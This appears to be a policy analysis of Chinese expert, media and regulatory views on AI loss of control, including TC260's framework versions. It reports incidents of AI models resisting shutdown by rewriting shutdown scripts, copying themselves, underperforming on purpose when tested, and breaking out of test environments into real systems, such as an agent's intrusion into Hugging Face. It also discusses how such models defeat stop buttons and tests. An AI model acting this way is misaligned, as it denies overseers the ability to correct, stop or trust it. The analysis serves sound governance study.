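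Some Chinese critics of American technology policy also fear losing control of AI. Li Yan directs an institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading national security think tank. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* summarises a 2025 interview in which she sharply criticised that policy. She also named loss of control over advanced, self-learning AI as one of two global risks, the other being that uncertainty about technology could lead great powers to misjudge each other.

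### Slowing down or building better defences

Scientists who think the danger is real disagree about what to do, and some have supported more than one answer. Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, wrote in 2015 about a "superbrain" that might surpass humans partly by improving itself. He hoped it would be less narrow-minded than humans, but said it remained to be seen whether people would meet angels or devils. He later co-wrote the 2021 paper on the dangers of AGI with Gao Wen and others, and signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause.

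By mid-2025 Huang was also arguing for stronger defences. In an interview that Logogram describes, he gave no sign of regretting his support for a pause, and he credited the letter, implausibly, with delaying OpenAI's GPT-5. But he also said that people should build a stronger shield rather than blunt a spear because it is too sharp. The comparison fits misuse better than loss of control. Secure software protects a hospital from a hacker, and perhaps from an escaped AI agent, but if AI systems also run the defences, those systems may be no more trustworthy than the ones they guard against. Huang has also said that people should invest as much in dealing with risks as in development, though he doubted that they would. His own academy has produced little research on AI safety.

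Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, wants safety and capability to advance together. He calls this the "45-degree law", after the line this would make on a graph of safety against capability. According to Concordia AI, he added a five-level scale for AGI with matching safety standards at the 2025 World AI Conference. A fourth-level system, for example, could outperform 99% of human experts in many fields and would have to be able to reflect on its own conduct.

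The law has two weaknesses. Capability and safety have no common unit, so the angle of the line depends on how the researcher scales the axes. Equal progress also may not be enough. If capability stands at 60 on some scale and safety at 20, and both rise by 30, safety is still 40 points behind.

Zhang Bo's view of intelligence raises a more basic problem for Zhou. Zhang has said that machines cannot become intelligent while fully under human control, because intelligence requires some freedom and initiative. If he is right, greater capability requires some loss of control, which research can reduce but not eliminate. In a 2022 speech in Wuzhen, Zhang said people had expected to lose control of robots only when the robots were about as intelligent as humans, but had already lost it while machine intelligence was still rudimentary. He was talking about how hard neural networks are to control,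 so this was *shikong* in the broad sense, not a warning of takeover.

Zhou's laboratory has worked extensively on the problem. In one of its studies, researchers created situations in which an AI agent might decide to copy itself without being told to, for instance because its computing resources were being cut. Concordia AI reports that more than half of the 21 models tested showed a tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication. But the field as a whole may not be keeping to Zhou's line. In May 2026 Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that, in Concordia's own monitoring of frontier models, safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating.

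A slowdown would give safety researchers time to catch up, but people in industry doubt one will happen. Chen Deli of DeepSeek said in November 2025 that a slowdown was unlikely because "everyone is trying to profit from" AI, Digitimes reported. His prediction about companies doesn't show that Zeng is wrong to want a slowdown.

### The case for a low priority

CAICT, the think tank under the industry ministry, makes the most systematic argument for worrying less. In a 58-page report on AI safety published on 24 November 2025, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* summarises, CAICT proposed ranking risks by how severe the harm would be, how likely it is and how mature the technology is. The table shows the three examples that CAICT rated on all three criteria.

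| Risk | Severity | Likelihood | Maturity of the technology | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious risks that current systems already show | High | High | Already in use | High |
| Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries | Relatively low | High | High | Medium |
| Self-awareness and loss of control in AGI | Very high | Low in the near term | Low | Medium to low |

CAICT accepts that AGI could escape control and that the result would be extremely serious. It ranks this risk below data leaks because it considers loss of control unlikely to happen soon and thinks the technology is immature.

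There is a good case for this ranking. Regulators have limited staff, and some dangers are already here. When CAICT tested 15 open-source coding models from Chinese companies, people without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. The models refused to rewrite malicious code only 53.7% of the time. A team that can fix only one problem this year could reasonably choose malicious code. It is also hard to design safeguards for a system nobody knows how to build, and work done too early may turn out to be useless.

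But the ranking doesn't account for how long preparation takes. A company can fix a leaking chatbot in weeks, so it loses little by waiting until a leak is likely. Now suppose loss of control becomes possible in 15 years and reliable safeguards take ten years to develop. A government that starts work when the danger is five years away will finish five years too late. If the safeguards took only three years, it would finish with two years to spare. Two people can agree on the probability and still disagree about priority because they disagree about how hard the safeguards are to develop.

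Zeng thinks it may take decades to give superintelligence reasons to protect people, which would make waiting very dangerous. Xue also argues for preparing in advance. He told People's Daily that societies once had decades or even a century to absorb a new technology, but one can now arrive like a tsunami. He also said that past experience is no guide to new problems.

CAICT partly anticipates this objection by also calling for long-term monitoring and technical preparation. But its own testing has moved away from long-term risks. Its first safety benchmark, in April 2024, covered whether models sought power or were hostile to humanity. According to ChinAI, political scientist Jeffrey Ding's newsletter, the update for the first quarter of 2025 reported only on hallucination, in which a model makes things up.

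The low probability is also uncertain. CAICT wrote in its January 2026 research report that the limits of large models' abilities are unclear, and that this causes problems including failures of alignment and even loss of control. It also said that the probability of events such as the use of AI for biological or chemical weapons is hard to calculate. Loss of control over AGI has never happened, so its probability must be at least as hard to estimate. A ranking that depends on this probability being low should therefore come with a wide margin of error, though this doesn't mean that the risk is high.

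Even a very small probability of losing control of AI may justify some precautions, especially those that impose little burden. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, proposes a law that would let the State Council temporarily suspend the development or deployment of specific high-risk AI technologies, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. Such a law would impose little burden until the government used it, and the government could not pass one quickly in an emergency. According to Concordia AI, Zhou cites scientists' warnings that misaligned superintelligence could threaten human survival, but admits that Chinese legal scholars disagree on whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law.

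### Doubts about current methods

Some scientists question whether today's models can lead to AGI or superintelligence. Zhu Songchun, who heads Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told Yuan (2025), in *Song-Chun Zhu*, that it is a misconception to equate general AI with big data, computing power and large models. He thinks a truly general system must complete unlimited tasks, notice for itself what needs doing, and decide based on its own values rather than being driven passively by data. Zhu wants China to pursue this through "small data, big tasks", and his institute would benefit if funders agreed.

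Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering raises a related doubt in China Daily's *Humans must keep control of artificial intelligence* (2026). He describes large models as language models that mostly use statistics to produce the most probable output, and says they lack real understanding of the physical world and struggle with practical industrial tasks.

If Zhu and Wu are right, the fear that a bigger chatbot will become a superintelligence is misplaced, but their arguments don't rule out loss of control. A system can do damage without human-like understanding, as the OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face showed. Wu made his comments in an interview about how to reduce the risks of AI agents.

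Zhu's argument may make the long-term problem look worse, because the system he hopes to build would choose its own tasks and act on its own values, which are the abilities that worry Zeng. Zhu believes the test he designed for general AI, which measures values as well as abilities, will also help with safety. But Yao's objection would apply to that test too, since a sufficiently intelligent system could pretend to have the right values.

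In *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析* (2025), the Fudan University philosopher Yang Qingfeng rejects the idea that AI will develop smoothly from narrow systems to AGI and then to superintelligence. Yang compares the path to a cracked rock that has not quite split. One of the cracks is the change from a tool to an agent. If the path has breaks like this, the pace of progress does not show how close superintelligence is, which makes forecasts that it is far off less reliable as well as forecasts that it is near.

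Other scholars dismiss superintelligence as new rhetoric or as entertainment. In *超级智能与存在论难题的破解* (2026), Yang agrees that they have noticed a real danger in how the media and industry talk about it, but thinks that dwelling on this misdirects the discussion. Dong Ting of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy argued in a September 2025 essay for the center that nobody can prove which AI risk is the greatest, so countries now compete to define it. That could explain why a government emphasises one risk over another, but a risk emphasised for political reasons could still be real.

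### What a signature shows

Several of these scientists have signed open letters and joint statements about AI. The table lists signatories from China whose names are well documented.

| Text | What it calls for | Signatories from China include |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4 | Huang Tiejun, Zeng Yi |
| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | Treating extinction from AI as a global priority | Zeng Yi, Zhang Ya-Qin |
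| Shanghai Consensus, July 2025 | Verifiable red lines for AI behaviour, among other measures | Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Fu Ying, Zhu Yibo |
| Superintelligence letter, October 2025 | No development of superintelligence until it is safe and has public support | Andrew Yao, Zhang Peng |

The signatories include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Xue, whom Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as an important external adviser to the State Council. They would probably not have signed if they had expected officials to object strongly. Their signatures are therefore evidence that senior figures in China can call for limits on advanced AI, but not that the government agrees.

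A signature is much weaker evidence of how likely the signatory thinks a disaster is. The 2023 statement compares extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war in a single sentence and gives no probability, so people who disagree widely about the odds could all sign it sincerely.

Signing doesn't always commit people to acting differently either. Zhang Peng, chief executive of the large-model developer Zhipu, and Zhu Yibo, co-founder of the AI company StepFun, may sincerely want rules that would bind every company but be unwilling to slow down alone. An executive who expects no such rules can also sign without risking much.

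We can infer even less from a missing name. American organisations wrote three of the four texts, so some Chinese scientists may never have received an invitation, and others may have agreed with the aim but disliked the wording.

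## How Chinese media discuss AI escaping human control

Most people in China who learn about loss of control over AI do so from newspapers, technology sites and social media, rather than from hearing experts such as Zeng Yi or Andrew Yao speak. State and commercial outlets both report that AI might escape human control, sometimes in very alarming terms, but they differ more over who is to blame.

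### State outlets

Global Times, a nationalist state-run tabloid, has treated the risk as an engineering problem. In early February 2026 it published Ma Jun's *生成式AI加速演进，新挑战怎么防*, a report on a talk by Wu Jiangxing of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. Wu argued that nobody can say exactly where generative AI stops being safe, because some of its flaws come from the computers it runs on and others from the statistics of its training data. He said that better training cannot remove all of these flaws and that people cannot supervise so many systems. He added that mock attacks, the usual security test, miss most failures because most involve no attacker. Wu blamed no company or country, and recommended safety standards like those of the car industry. He worried about AI making mistakes in power grids and banks, which is *shikong* only in the broad sense.

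On 16 September, two days after TC260 released its new framework, China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) printed excerpts from Wen Yuheng's television interview about it. Wen was concerned about AI agents because what they do online now affects the physical world. He did not blame anyone, recommended that companies follow the framework, and called for trust between major countries.

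The tone changes when the subject is American policy. In Science and Technology Daily on 8 July, Hu Dingkun's *谁才是全球AI领域的“超级反派”？* (2026) ("Who is the real supervillain of global AI?") attacked American politicians for portraying Chinese AI as a threat. The United States had recently restricted the release of some of its best models on safety grounds, and Hu called this "America First" applied to AI. But Hu urged the two countries to manage AI's risks together. A People's Daily commentary on 1 June had also welcomed joint work on AI, though Trivium China's *US-China AI safety talk comes with conditions* (2026) stressed that the welcome was conditional.

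On 6 August the Global Times website published a response to an American article about the danger of Chinese models being used for cyberattacks. The dispute was about misuse of AI rather than loss of control. In Suo Yanqi's report (2026), the international relations scholar Wang Yiwei compared the American author to a thief shouting "stop thief", because the US military uses AI in war. But Wang also said that China should face up to the security risks of its own open-source models.

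State editors also choose which of a scientist's opinions to print. In July, Global Times' *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC* (2026) quoted Zeng Yi on China's institutional advantages in developing AI for good. The article did not mention that he fears superintelligence, although People's Daily and China Daily have both published his reasons.

### Technology sites and social platforms

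Commercial outlets take much of their material on loss of control from American sources. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (Duff, 2026) examined 61 mainland Chinese sources that discussed one of four Western essays predicting superintelligence within a few years. The essays included *AI 2027*, a scenario of a US–China race to superintelligence, and *The Adolescence of Technology* by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Of the 61 sources, 85% summarised the essay without taking a position on it.

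Duff describes this coverage as serious and sympathetic, which is true of some of it. But a writer who summarizes the essay neutrally may not agree with it, and an editor might translate a prediction of doom to attract readers.

The most influential commercial sources were AI Era (新智元) and Synced (机器之心), WeChat accounts with millions of followers each. Mainstream sites regularly republish their articles, so the technology press and social media overlap. On Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, threads about Amodei's essay drew nearly 280,000 views. One user compared humanity to passengers discussing dinner in the back of a car whose front wheels are already over a cliff.

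Such a striking comment may not be typical. The Chinese professor whom Field and colleagues interviewed described Weibo's users as sceptical. Zhihu's users may be more worried than Weibo's, or people who open a thread about AI doom may be more worried than people who don't.

### A resignation and an essay

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, backed him. CBS News (2026) reported that Hubinger put the chance that AI could kill all humans within the next ten years at more than 10%.

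The Global Times website reported this the next day without hostility. Lin Zeyu's *美研究员发出“末日警告”* (2026) ("American researchers issue 'doomsday warning'") retold a story from the American outlet Axios at length and did not mention China. It gave one sentence to critics who thought the companies were hyping their products to raise their valuations and attract favourable regulation, then repeated Axios's observation that alarm inside the companies was growing.

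Three commercial outlets published longer articles on 10 September. *AI十年内会杀死全人类？* (2026) ("Will AI kill all humans within ten years?"), from the technology site Zimubang (字母榜), blamed the race between American laboratories. It said that each laboratory fears the technology but wants to build it first because it thinks the others will be less careful. The article compared the laboratories to the Norse gods, who know that Ragnarok will destroy them and respond by training warriors for the last battle, but argued that the companies, unlike the gods, still have a choice.

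AI Era was more alarmed and also blamed investors. Its *浏览破亿！Anthropic对齐负责人亲认* (2026) also overstated the warning. Lin and Zimubang both translated Hubinger as admitting that Anthropic was not clearly on track to solve superintelligence alignment. AI Era translated him as saying that Anthropic was clearly not on track, which is a much worse admission.

ifanr's *Anthropic研究员辞职刷屏* (2026), from another technology site, gave the marketing charge the most careful hearing. Companies that warn of their product's power may also raise its status, and make themselves the authority on the danger they create. But Coxon had left about two months before some of his Anthropic shares would have become his, so he had given up money by leaving. ifanr concluded that this made him worth listening to but did not prove him right. It recommended access for independent evaluators, safe ways for staff to report problems,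 and agreed levels of dangerous capability at which development must pause. It also warned against safety rules that would permanently protect a few companies.

On 12 September, Amodei published a new essay calling for slower development of frontier AI, tighter controls on chip exports to China, and action against Chinese companies that train their models on the output of American ones. The next day, a Global Times comment (2026) called the essay a "Cold War script" whose true purpose was to contain China. China's foreign ministry called it fearmongering, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). President Trump also dismissed calls to slow down, and on 14 September he blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, as The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026) reported.

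Global Times acknowledged the risk, describing loss of control as a problem for all humanity. It argued against Amodei's proposals by saying that shutting China out of AI supply chains would make the loss of control he had warned about more likely.

The next day, a longer Global Times article, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), added the commercial explanation. It quoted Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, as saying that a company gains policy importance and a higher valuation if people believe its technology will decide the future of civilisation. Liu still thought long-term risks should be taken seriously. Much of the article's other support came from Western critics quoted by the BBC, the Atlantic and the Associated Press, so the "American marketing" reading comes partly from the United States.

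All three readings can be true at once. AI might endanger everyone, Anthropic might profit from saying so, and Amodei might use the danger to argue for restricting China. Global Times was right about the last, since Amodei wrote that his measures would slow China and widen America's lead. But this does not show that containment was his real purpose, because someone who sincerely feared losing control of AI and distrusted the Chinese government could have proposed the same measures.

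The newspaper's tone changed between 9 and 13 September, although the subject and the company were the same. The researchers had warned of extinction and asked nothing of China, while Amodei wanted to slow China down. Talk of extinction alone did not provoke the newspaper, though the comparison is imperfect because Lin wrote a news report and the later text was a comment.

### Models that broke into real systems

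In 2026, Chinese outlets could report on actual break-ins by AI systems instead of predictions. An OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had also entered real systems during tests.

On 25 July the news portal ifeng retold a Reuters investigation under a headline about an OpenAI model's *shikong* (loss of control). ifeng's *OpenAI模型失控始末* (2026) blamed OpenAI, which had taken at least a week to realise that the intruder was its own agent. OpenAI told Reuters that the account contained inaccuracies but did not identify them.

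A day later China News Weekly (2026), a state-owned magazine, was more sceptical. It noted that some internet users saw the television series *Westworld*, in which machines awaken and rebel, coming true. But Liu Zhiyuan, a computer scientist at Tsinghua, told the magazine that the case showed people overestimate the risk of loss of control, because AI is still essentially a tool. The magazine still warned that the safety problem was growing, as people who used to worry about AI's wrong answers now have to worry about its actions.

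Headlines were often less cautious. On 1 August IT Home's *OpenAI发现更多AI智能体失控迹象* (2026) reported further signs of agents out of control, although one of Reuters' sources had said the escapes had limited effects. The headline is accurate in the broad sense of *shikong*, but it would badly mislead a reader who expected the narrow one.

The marketing explanation does not fit these incidents well. A company advertising a powerful model would be unlikely to choose to discover a break-in only after the victim had called the FBI. The incidents also give little support to the case for restricting China, since the models were American. It is easier to see them as a shared danger or as American carelessness, and Chinese editors can publish either interpretation without criticising anyone in China.

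On 27 September, two weeks after the hostile comment on Amodei's essay, Synced's *刚刚，OpenAI又停训了* (2026) reported that OpenAI had stopped a training run after another agent got out onto the internet. Synced found this escape more troubling because OpenAI had already strengthened its safeguards.

### Where are the doomers?

*Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?*, a March 2026 New York Times article by Vivian Wang, offers several explanations for Chinese optimism about AI. One is that officials "may also be silencing" pessimists because they want AI to drive the economy. As evidence, Wang reported that censors had removed posts about self-driving car crashes that had attracted wide attention, and that state media had likened worries about taxi drivers' jobs to those of the Luddites, the English workers who smashed machines in the early nineteenth century. China also bans independent trade unions,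 which in the West have been among AI's loudest critics.

This is good evidence that some complaints about AI are unwelcome, but none of it concerns AI escaping human control. Crashes are accidents, and comparing people to Luddites mocks their opinion but doesn't remove it.

Warnings about losing control of AI circulate widely. All four essays in Duff's study appeared to be freely accessible in mainland China, and The Paper, a state outlet, covered two of them. In September the Global Times website carried the prediction that AI might kill everyone. Censors would probably not have allowed this if they were trying to suppress fear of losing control.

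However, most of the warnings came from Americans, and coverage of them does not mean that China has many public pessimists of its own. The technology writer Afra Wang suggests a reason other than censorship why it might have few. In *Mandate of AI* (2026), she argues that the AI industry defines the future in Silicon Valley, while in China the state does, and the industry is one of its instruments. On this view, a Chinese executive who predicted the end of humanity would be taking over the state's role. If she is right, China's public pessimists should be mostly scientists rather than company founders, and most of them are.

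### Risk or blame

Censors might object to the danger a text describes or to the people it blames. The cases so far point towards blame.

| Text | Danger | Who is to blame | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic researchers' warnings | Human extinction | American companies | Spread widely, including on a state website |
| Wu's talk | AI that people cannot fully supervise | Nobody in particular | Global Times reported it |
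| Passages on China in *The Adolescence of Technology* | AI used to seize or keep power | The Chinese Communist Party | Several outlets cut or softened them |
| Posts on self-driving crashes | Injury and death on the road | Probably Chinese carmakers or regulators | Censors removed some |

Warnings that AI could cause human extinction spread freely, while posts about car crashes disappeared. This suggests that the size of the danger was not the main factor in which content was removed.

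Wall Street News, a Chinese financial site, published a nearly complete translation of Amodei's January essay. It left out the paragraph that singled out the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) as a threat but kept his general account of how authoritarian governments could misuse AI. A translation from a headhunting company changed "CCP" to "large state entities". According to Duff, only 18% of the sources on the essay mentioned competition between the United States and China.

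Duff thinks that individual writers and editors probably made these cuts without orders from the state. Some may have been afraid, and others may have thought their readers preferred technology to geopolitics. The cuts may therefore differ from those a censor would have made.

Duff's study is also limited to articles that were still online. If censors had deleted many angry essays about loss of control, the remaining ones would look just as calm. Audience size could explain the pattern too. Duff estimates that the two most popular essays each reached more than a million readers, which may be only about one Chinese adult in a thousand. Censors may tolerate a frightening idea among technology enthusiasts and act only when anger spreads more widely, as it did after the crashes.

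The table lacks the most useful case, a text that blames a Chinese company or regulator for losing control of an AI system. Kimi K3's evasion of a British test in August 2026 would be a good case to study. Researchers could save 1,000 posts blaming its developer, Moonshot AI, and 1,000 blaming OpenAI for a similar escape, matched by number of views, and check a week later which had disappeared. Some people delete their own posts, but that should affect both groups about equally. If 50 posts had gone from each group, it would seem to make no difference which company was blamed. If 50 of the OpenAI posts and 300 of the Moonshot posts had gone, that would show that people in China can discuss loss of control much more freely when the company at fault is American.

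## What Chinese leaders and regulators have said

Chinese officials have called for AI to remain under human control since at least 2021. Warnings about losing that control are newer and have become much more specific. In 2024, regulators first described AI trying to take control from people, and by September 2026 they were citing reports of models that had refused to shut down. The most detailed warnings appear in documents that do not bind companies.

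### From a user's right to a leader's warning

The phrase "always under human control" started as a principle for users. China's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence*, written by an expert committee in 2021, put it at the end of a clause on individual choice, which said people should be free to refuse an AI service, leave an interaction or stop a system at any time. Users can have this kind of control even if the company running the system doesn't understand it. Xi adopted the phrase in his Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, which, according to Xinhua, also called for AI technology to become safer, more reliable, more controllable and fairer.

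China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, had used stronger language that July, when he and Zeng Yi both addressed the Security Council. In remarks that MIRI quotes, Zhang said countries must keep AI from becoming "a runaway wild horse" and make sure that people could "press the stop button at critical moments". He also wanted them to ensure that "risks beyond human control do not occur". He was partly talking about weapons, since he turned next to autonomous killing. But the runaway horse also describes AI that no longer obeys people, which is a broader concern than a user's right to leave.

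Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang warned at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January 2025 that reckless competition between countries over AI would lead to a "gray rhino", a Chinese policy term for an obvious and likely threat that people neglect. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* notes that Ding is one of China's top seven leaders and that no senior official had applied the term to AI competition before. When officials used it about finance, concrete government action tended to follow.

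The rhino Ding warned about was the race between countries, not an AI system. The two dangers are connected because a laboratory in a race has less time for safety checks. Ding compared safety to a car's brakes, without which nobody can accelerate with confidence on a motorway. In this comparison, safety makes fast development possible, and there is no reason to slow down if the safety measures work.

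On 25 February 2025 the government replaced its 2005 National Emergency Response Plan with one that lists AI safety among the risks to monitor, next to animal epidemics and financial anomalies. Three days later Xi led a Politburo study session on public security. Concordia AI says leaders there grouped AI with natural disasters, industrial accidents, and food and drug safety. They favoured preventing such harms over responding to them. Because *anquan* is a broad word, officials could apply the emergency plan's AI entry to a rogue agent or to a wave of AI-written rumours.

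Xi mentioned loss of control at another Politburo study session, in January 2026. Rebecca Arcesati wrote in the DigiChina forum that he was discussing future technologies in general, and that his first known mention of losing control of AI specifically came in July. The New York Times reported in March that Xi had told party leaders AI must not "spiral out of control". If he said that in January, he may have had AI in mind six months earlier than Arcesati thought, or the newspaper may have reported a remark about several technologies as one about AI.

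### Two versions of one speech

On 17 July 2026 Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Near the end of his speech, he called on people to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" (*shikong*), according to the official English translation, which Yunnan province's foreign affairs office posted beside the Chinese. Xinhua published the full Chinese text the same day. *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), an English summary from the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that he wanted AI to be "always under human control" but leaves out his mention of losing control of it.

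The ministry's summary leaves out the whole paragraph that contains these words. The ministry was probably not trying to hide them, since the summary also leaves out harmless lines, such as one calling AI a "trusted tool", and the full English translation was public. But foreign readers who rely on the summary will miss the newest part of what Xi said about control and see only the part that repeats a phrase that was already five years old.

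The English translation also weakens the sentence. Xi used a Chinese construction meaning that the faster AI advances, the more promptly people must improve their measures against loss of control. In the English, AI's "staggering speed" is only background to a general call for constant improvement. Under the Chinese wording, officials would fall short of what Xi asked for if AI began to advance twice as fast and safeguards kept improving at the old rate.

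Xi did not explain what he meant by *shikong*. In his main passage on risk, he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and for preventing "abuses and malicious use". These measures would help against both an AI system that escapes human control and people who use AI for fraud. He also asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a common Chinese complaint about American technology restrictions.

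Two days later, a Xinhua commentary for domestic readers repeated the sentence on loss of control. It added that China was working to stop AI technology from escaping control and turning against human wellbeing. The dangers it listed were biased algorithms, people seeing only information that suits them, and misuse of data, although the wording sounds like a warning about rogue AI. A county official who read the commentary would learn that loss of control mattered to Xi, but would probably think first of apps and privacy.

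Specialists in the DigiChina forum interpreted the speech in different ways. Arcesati thought the explicit reference to *shikong* was new and probably meant AI systems misbehaving, but she saw no clear sign that the leadership worried about misalignment as international safety researchers understand it. The phrase "inherent and secondary risks" was one possible hint, since "inherent" could refer to flaws in a model's design.

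Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, was struck by where Xi put that phrase. Chinese leaders had usually mentioned safety at the end of their remarks or in a list, but Xi made it the second of his four points. He had also discussed AI safety in more depth at a national science conference a few days earlier. Lu thinks Chinese decision-makers considered the safety of large models a distant problem while China's models lagged behind the best, and take it more seriously now that those models have nearly caught up. She left open whether the shift was strategic or opportunistic.

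Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China expected Xi's remarks about human control to have practical consequences, most likely more testing of models before release and stricter rules on what companies could release. She also noted that Xi had reaffirmed his support for open-source AI despite its risks. A company cannot recall an open-source model once other people have downloaded it, so if Xi's remarks become policy, regulators will have to decide whether some models are too dangerous to release as open source.

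### The security minister's warning

On 13 September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote in a government outlet that advanced American models could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure. The Straits Times reports that he named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber and called for much stronger AI security.

Chen's warning would make sense even if both models obeyed their operators perfectly. An intelligence agency could, for example, use one of them to find weaknesses in a Chinese power grid. Chen's article is therefore evidence of fear of foreign attack, not of fear that AI will escape human control.

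The CAC's own warning came a day later, when TC260 published the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework under the regulator's guidance. The framework covers both attacks that people order and attacks that nobody orders. It says that an agent with a legitimate task may break the rules, form its own intention to attack and hack into other systems, which in severe cases could cause a widespread cyber incident without warning. Chen and the CAC may want many of the same defences, but an attack that nobody ordered could just as easily come from a Chinese model inside a Chinese company.

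### How the framework changed

Successive versions of the framework show how the regulators' advisers have changed their minds. The yearly updates also help the CAC keep its influence over AI policy, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

The first version of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) listed escape from human control as its last risk, among the ethical risks of using AI and after discrimination and disruption of the social order. It described a future AI acquiring outside resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and "attempting to seize control from humans". None of the framework's four principles mentioned this risk.

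The proposed remedy was weak. TC260 recommended only one technical measure for this scenario, which was efficient emergency controls for AI systems in government, critical infrastructure and other key sectors. A hospital that followed this advice could shut down its diagnostic software in an emergency. But the advice did not cover a laboratory whose unreleased model was copying itself, although the scenario is more likely to begin there.

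The 2025 version describes a scenario in which AI makes a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence before seeking resources and power, The Straits Times reports. It also adds a fifth principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". According to an expert commentary on the CAC's website, the principle is meant to guard against risks to human survival.

Under the new safeguards described by Sheehan and Singer, developers were to build in "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations, and humans were to keep the final say at critical stages. TC260 put human control first in a new appendix on trustworthy AI. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considered the attention to extreme risks one of the version's most important changes.

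In the 2026 version, TC260 treats part of the danger as present rather than future. It classes escape from human control as a secondary risk, but now lists some of the behaviour that could lead to it among the inherent risks of models. It says that, to complete a task, a model may take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, get round safeguards, deceive its testers, hide its abilities or refuse instructions. In 2024, acquiring outside resources was part of a scenario about the future.

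A box in the new text gives examples from industry reports. Some models changed or disabled the shutdown script and kept working after users told them to shut down. Others performed worse on purpose when they noticed they were being tested. Still others broke out of their test environments and into real outside systems to improve their scores. TC260 says only a few models have done this, but concludes that it raises new doubts about whether people can interrupt AI systems and whether safety tests work.

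The explanation for why a model might do these things also changed. In the 2024 scenario, self-awareness came before the attempt to seize control, so a reader who thought machines could never be conscious had a reason to dismiss it. The new entry on model behaviour requires only a model that will break rules to finish a task. TC260 also lists insufficient alignment during training as a cause, because it leaves a model without a real grasp of its safety rules. This partly answers Arcesati's doubt, since a text prepared under the guidance of Xi's regulator two months after his speech shows concern about misalignment, even though the speech itself may not.

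The table compares the three versions.

| Subject | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape from human control | Last of the ethical risks of using AI | Follows a sudden "leap" in intelligence | Secondary risk, with deception and refusal of orders now listed as inherent risks |
| Principle on loss of control | None | Added, to protect human survival according to an expert commentary | Kept, and now singles out the behaviour of agents |
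| Main safeguards | Emergency controls in key sectors | Circuit breakers, one-click control, final human decision | Repeated testing, with checks by companies, third parties and regulators |
| Grading of risks | General call to grade systems | By intelligence, application and scale | By the same three factors, with safeguards to match |
| AI agents | No separate entry | No separate entry | Own category of risk and own appendix |

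Some of the new wording came directly from Xi. The principle on loss of control ends with a verbatim copy of his July sentence about laws, monitoring, early warning, emergency response and human control. Passages like this show that the drafters were following the leadership, but they are weak evidence of the drafters' own views.

The preface's warning that AI's self-acceleration might outrun human control is more informative, because Xi's speech contains nothing like it. TC260 links the acceleration to models that optimise themselves and improve "recursively" (自我递归提升). Zheng Nanning had used very similar words at the World AI Conference a year earlier. The similarity shows that the regulator's text is now close to the arguments of worried scientists, though it doesn't prove that the drafters borrowed from Zheng.

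The 2026 version also adds risks to human survival and development to the list of harms that call for prompt action. The 2024 list covered national security, the public interest and individual rights. TC260 now also wants research into shared rules for catastrophic risks. In both versions, however, the first priority is to promote AI innovation.

### Stop buttons, grades and agents

Some evidence in the 2026 version casts doubt on safeguards that officials proposed earlier. Zhang Jun's stop button and the circuit breakers proposed in 2025 work only if the system cannot interfere with them. A model that rewrites its shutdown script disables the button before anyone presses it. A switch that cuts the power from outside would be harder to defeat, but it would not stop copies running on someone else's servers.

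The newer approach relies more on testing. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped write the framework, told CCTV News that companies would assess themselves, third parties would verify the results, and regulators would spot-check some of them. Testers would adjust their methods as the technology changed. This is better than one test before release, but all three groups could still miss a model that recognises tests and behaves well during them.

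Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, said China urgently needed regular professional testing to detect contaminated training data and back doors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of safety guardrails. Wang did not mention tests for deception or resistance to shutdown, so the testing that officials consider most urgent does not seem to cover the danger the framework describes.

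Grading is meant to match safeguards to the size of the risk. The 2024 version of the framework contained only a general proposal for grading. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from a European project that follows Chinese standards, lists the grading principles among the main changes in the 2025 version. A system's grade depends on how intelligent it is, what people use it for and how widely they use it.

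How regulators combine these factors could decide whether grading helps prevent loss of control. Suppose they score each factor from 1 to 5. A very capable model that a company uses only for its own research might get 5 for intelligence, 2 for application and 1 for scale. A simple customer-service chatbot with 100 million users might get 2, 2 and 5. If regulators average the scores, the chatbot ranks higher, with 3.0 against 2.7. If they use the highest score, the two systems tie. Yet the research model is much more likely to escape human control. The OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face did so during testing, before it had any customers.

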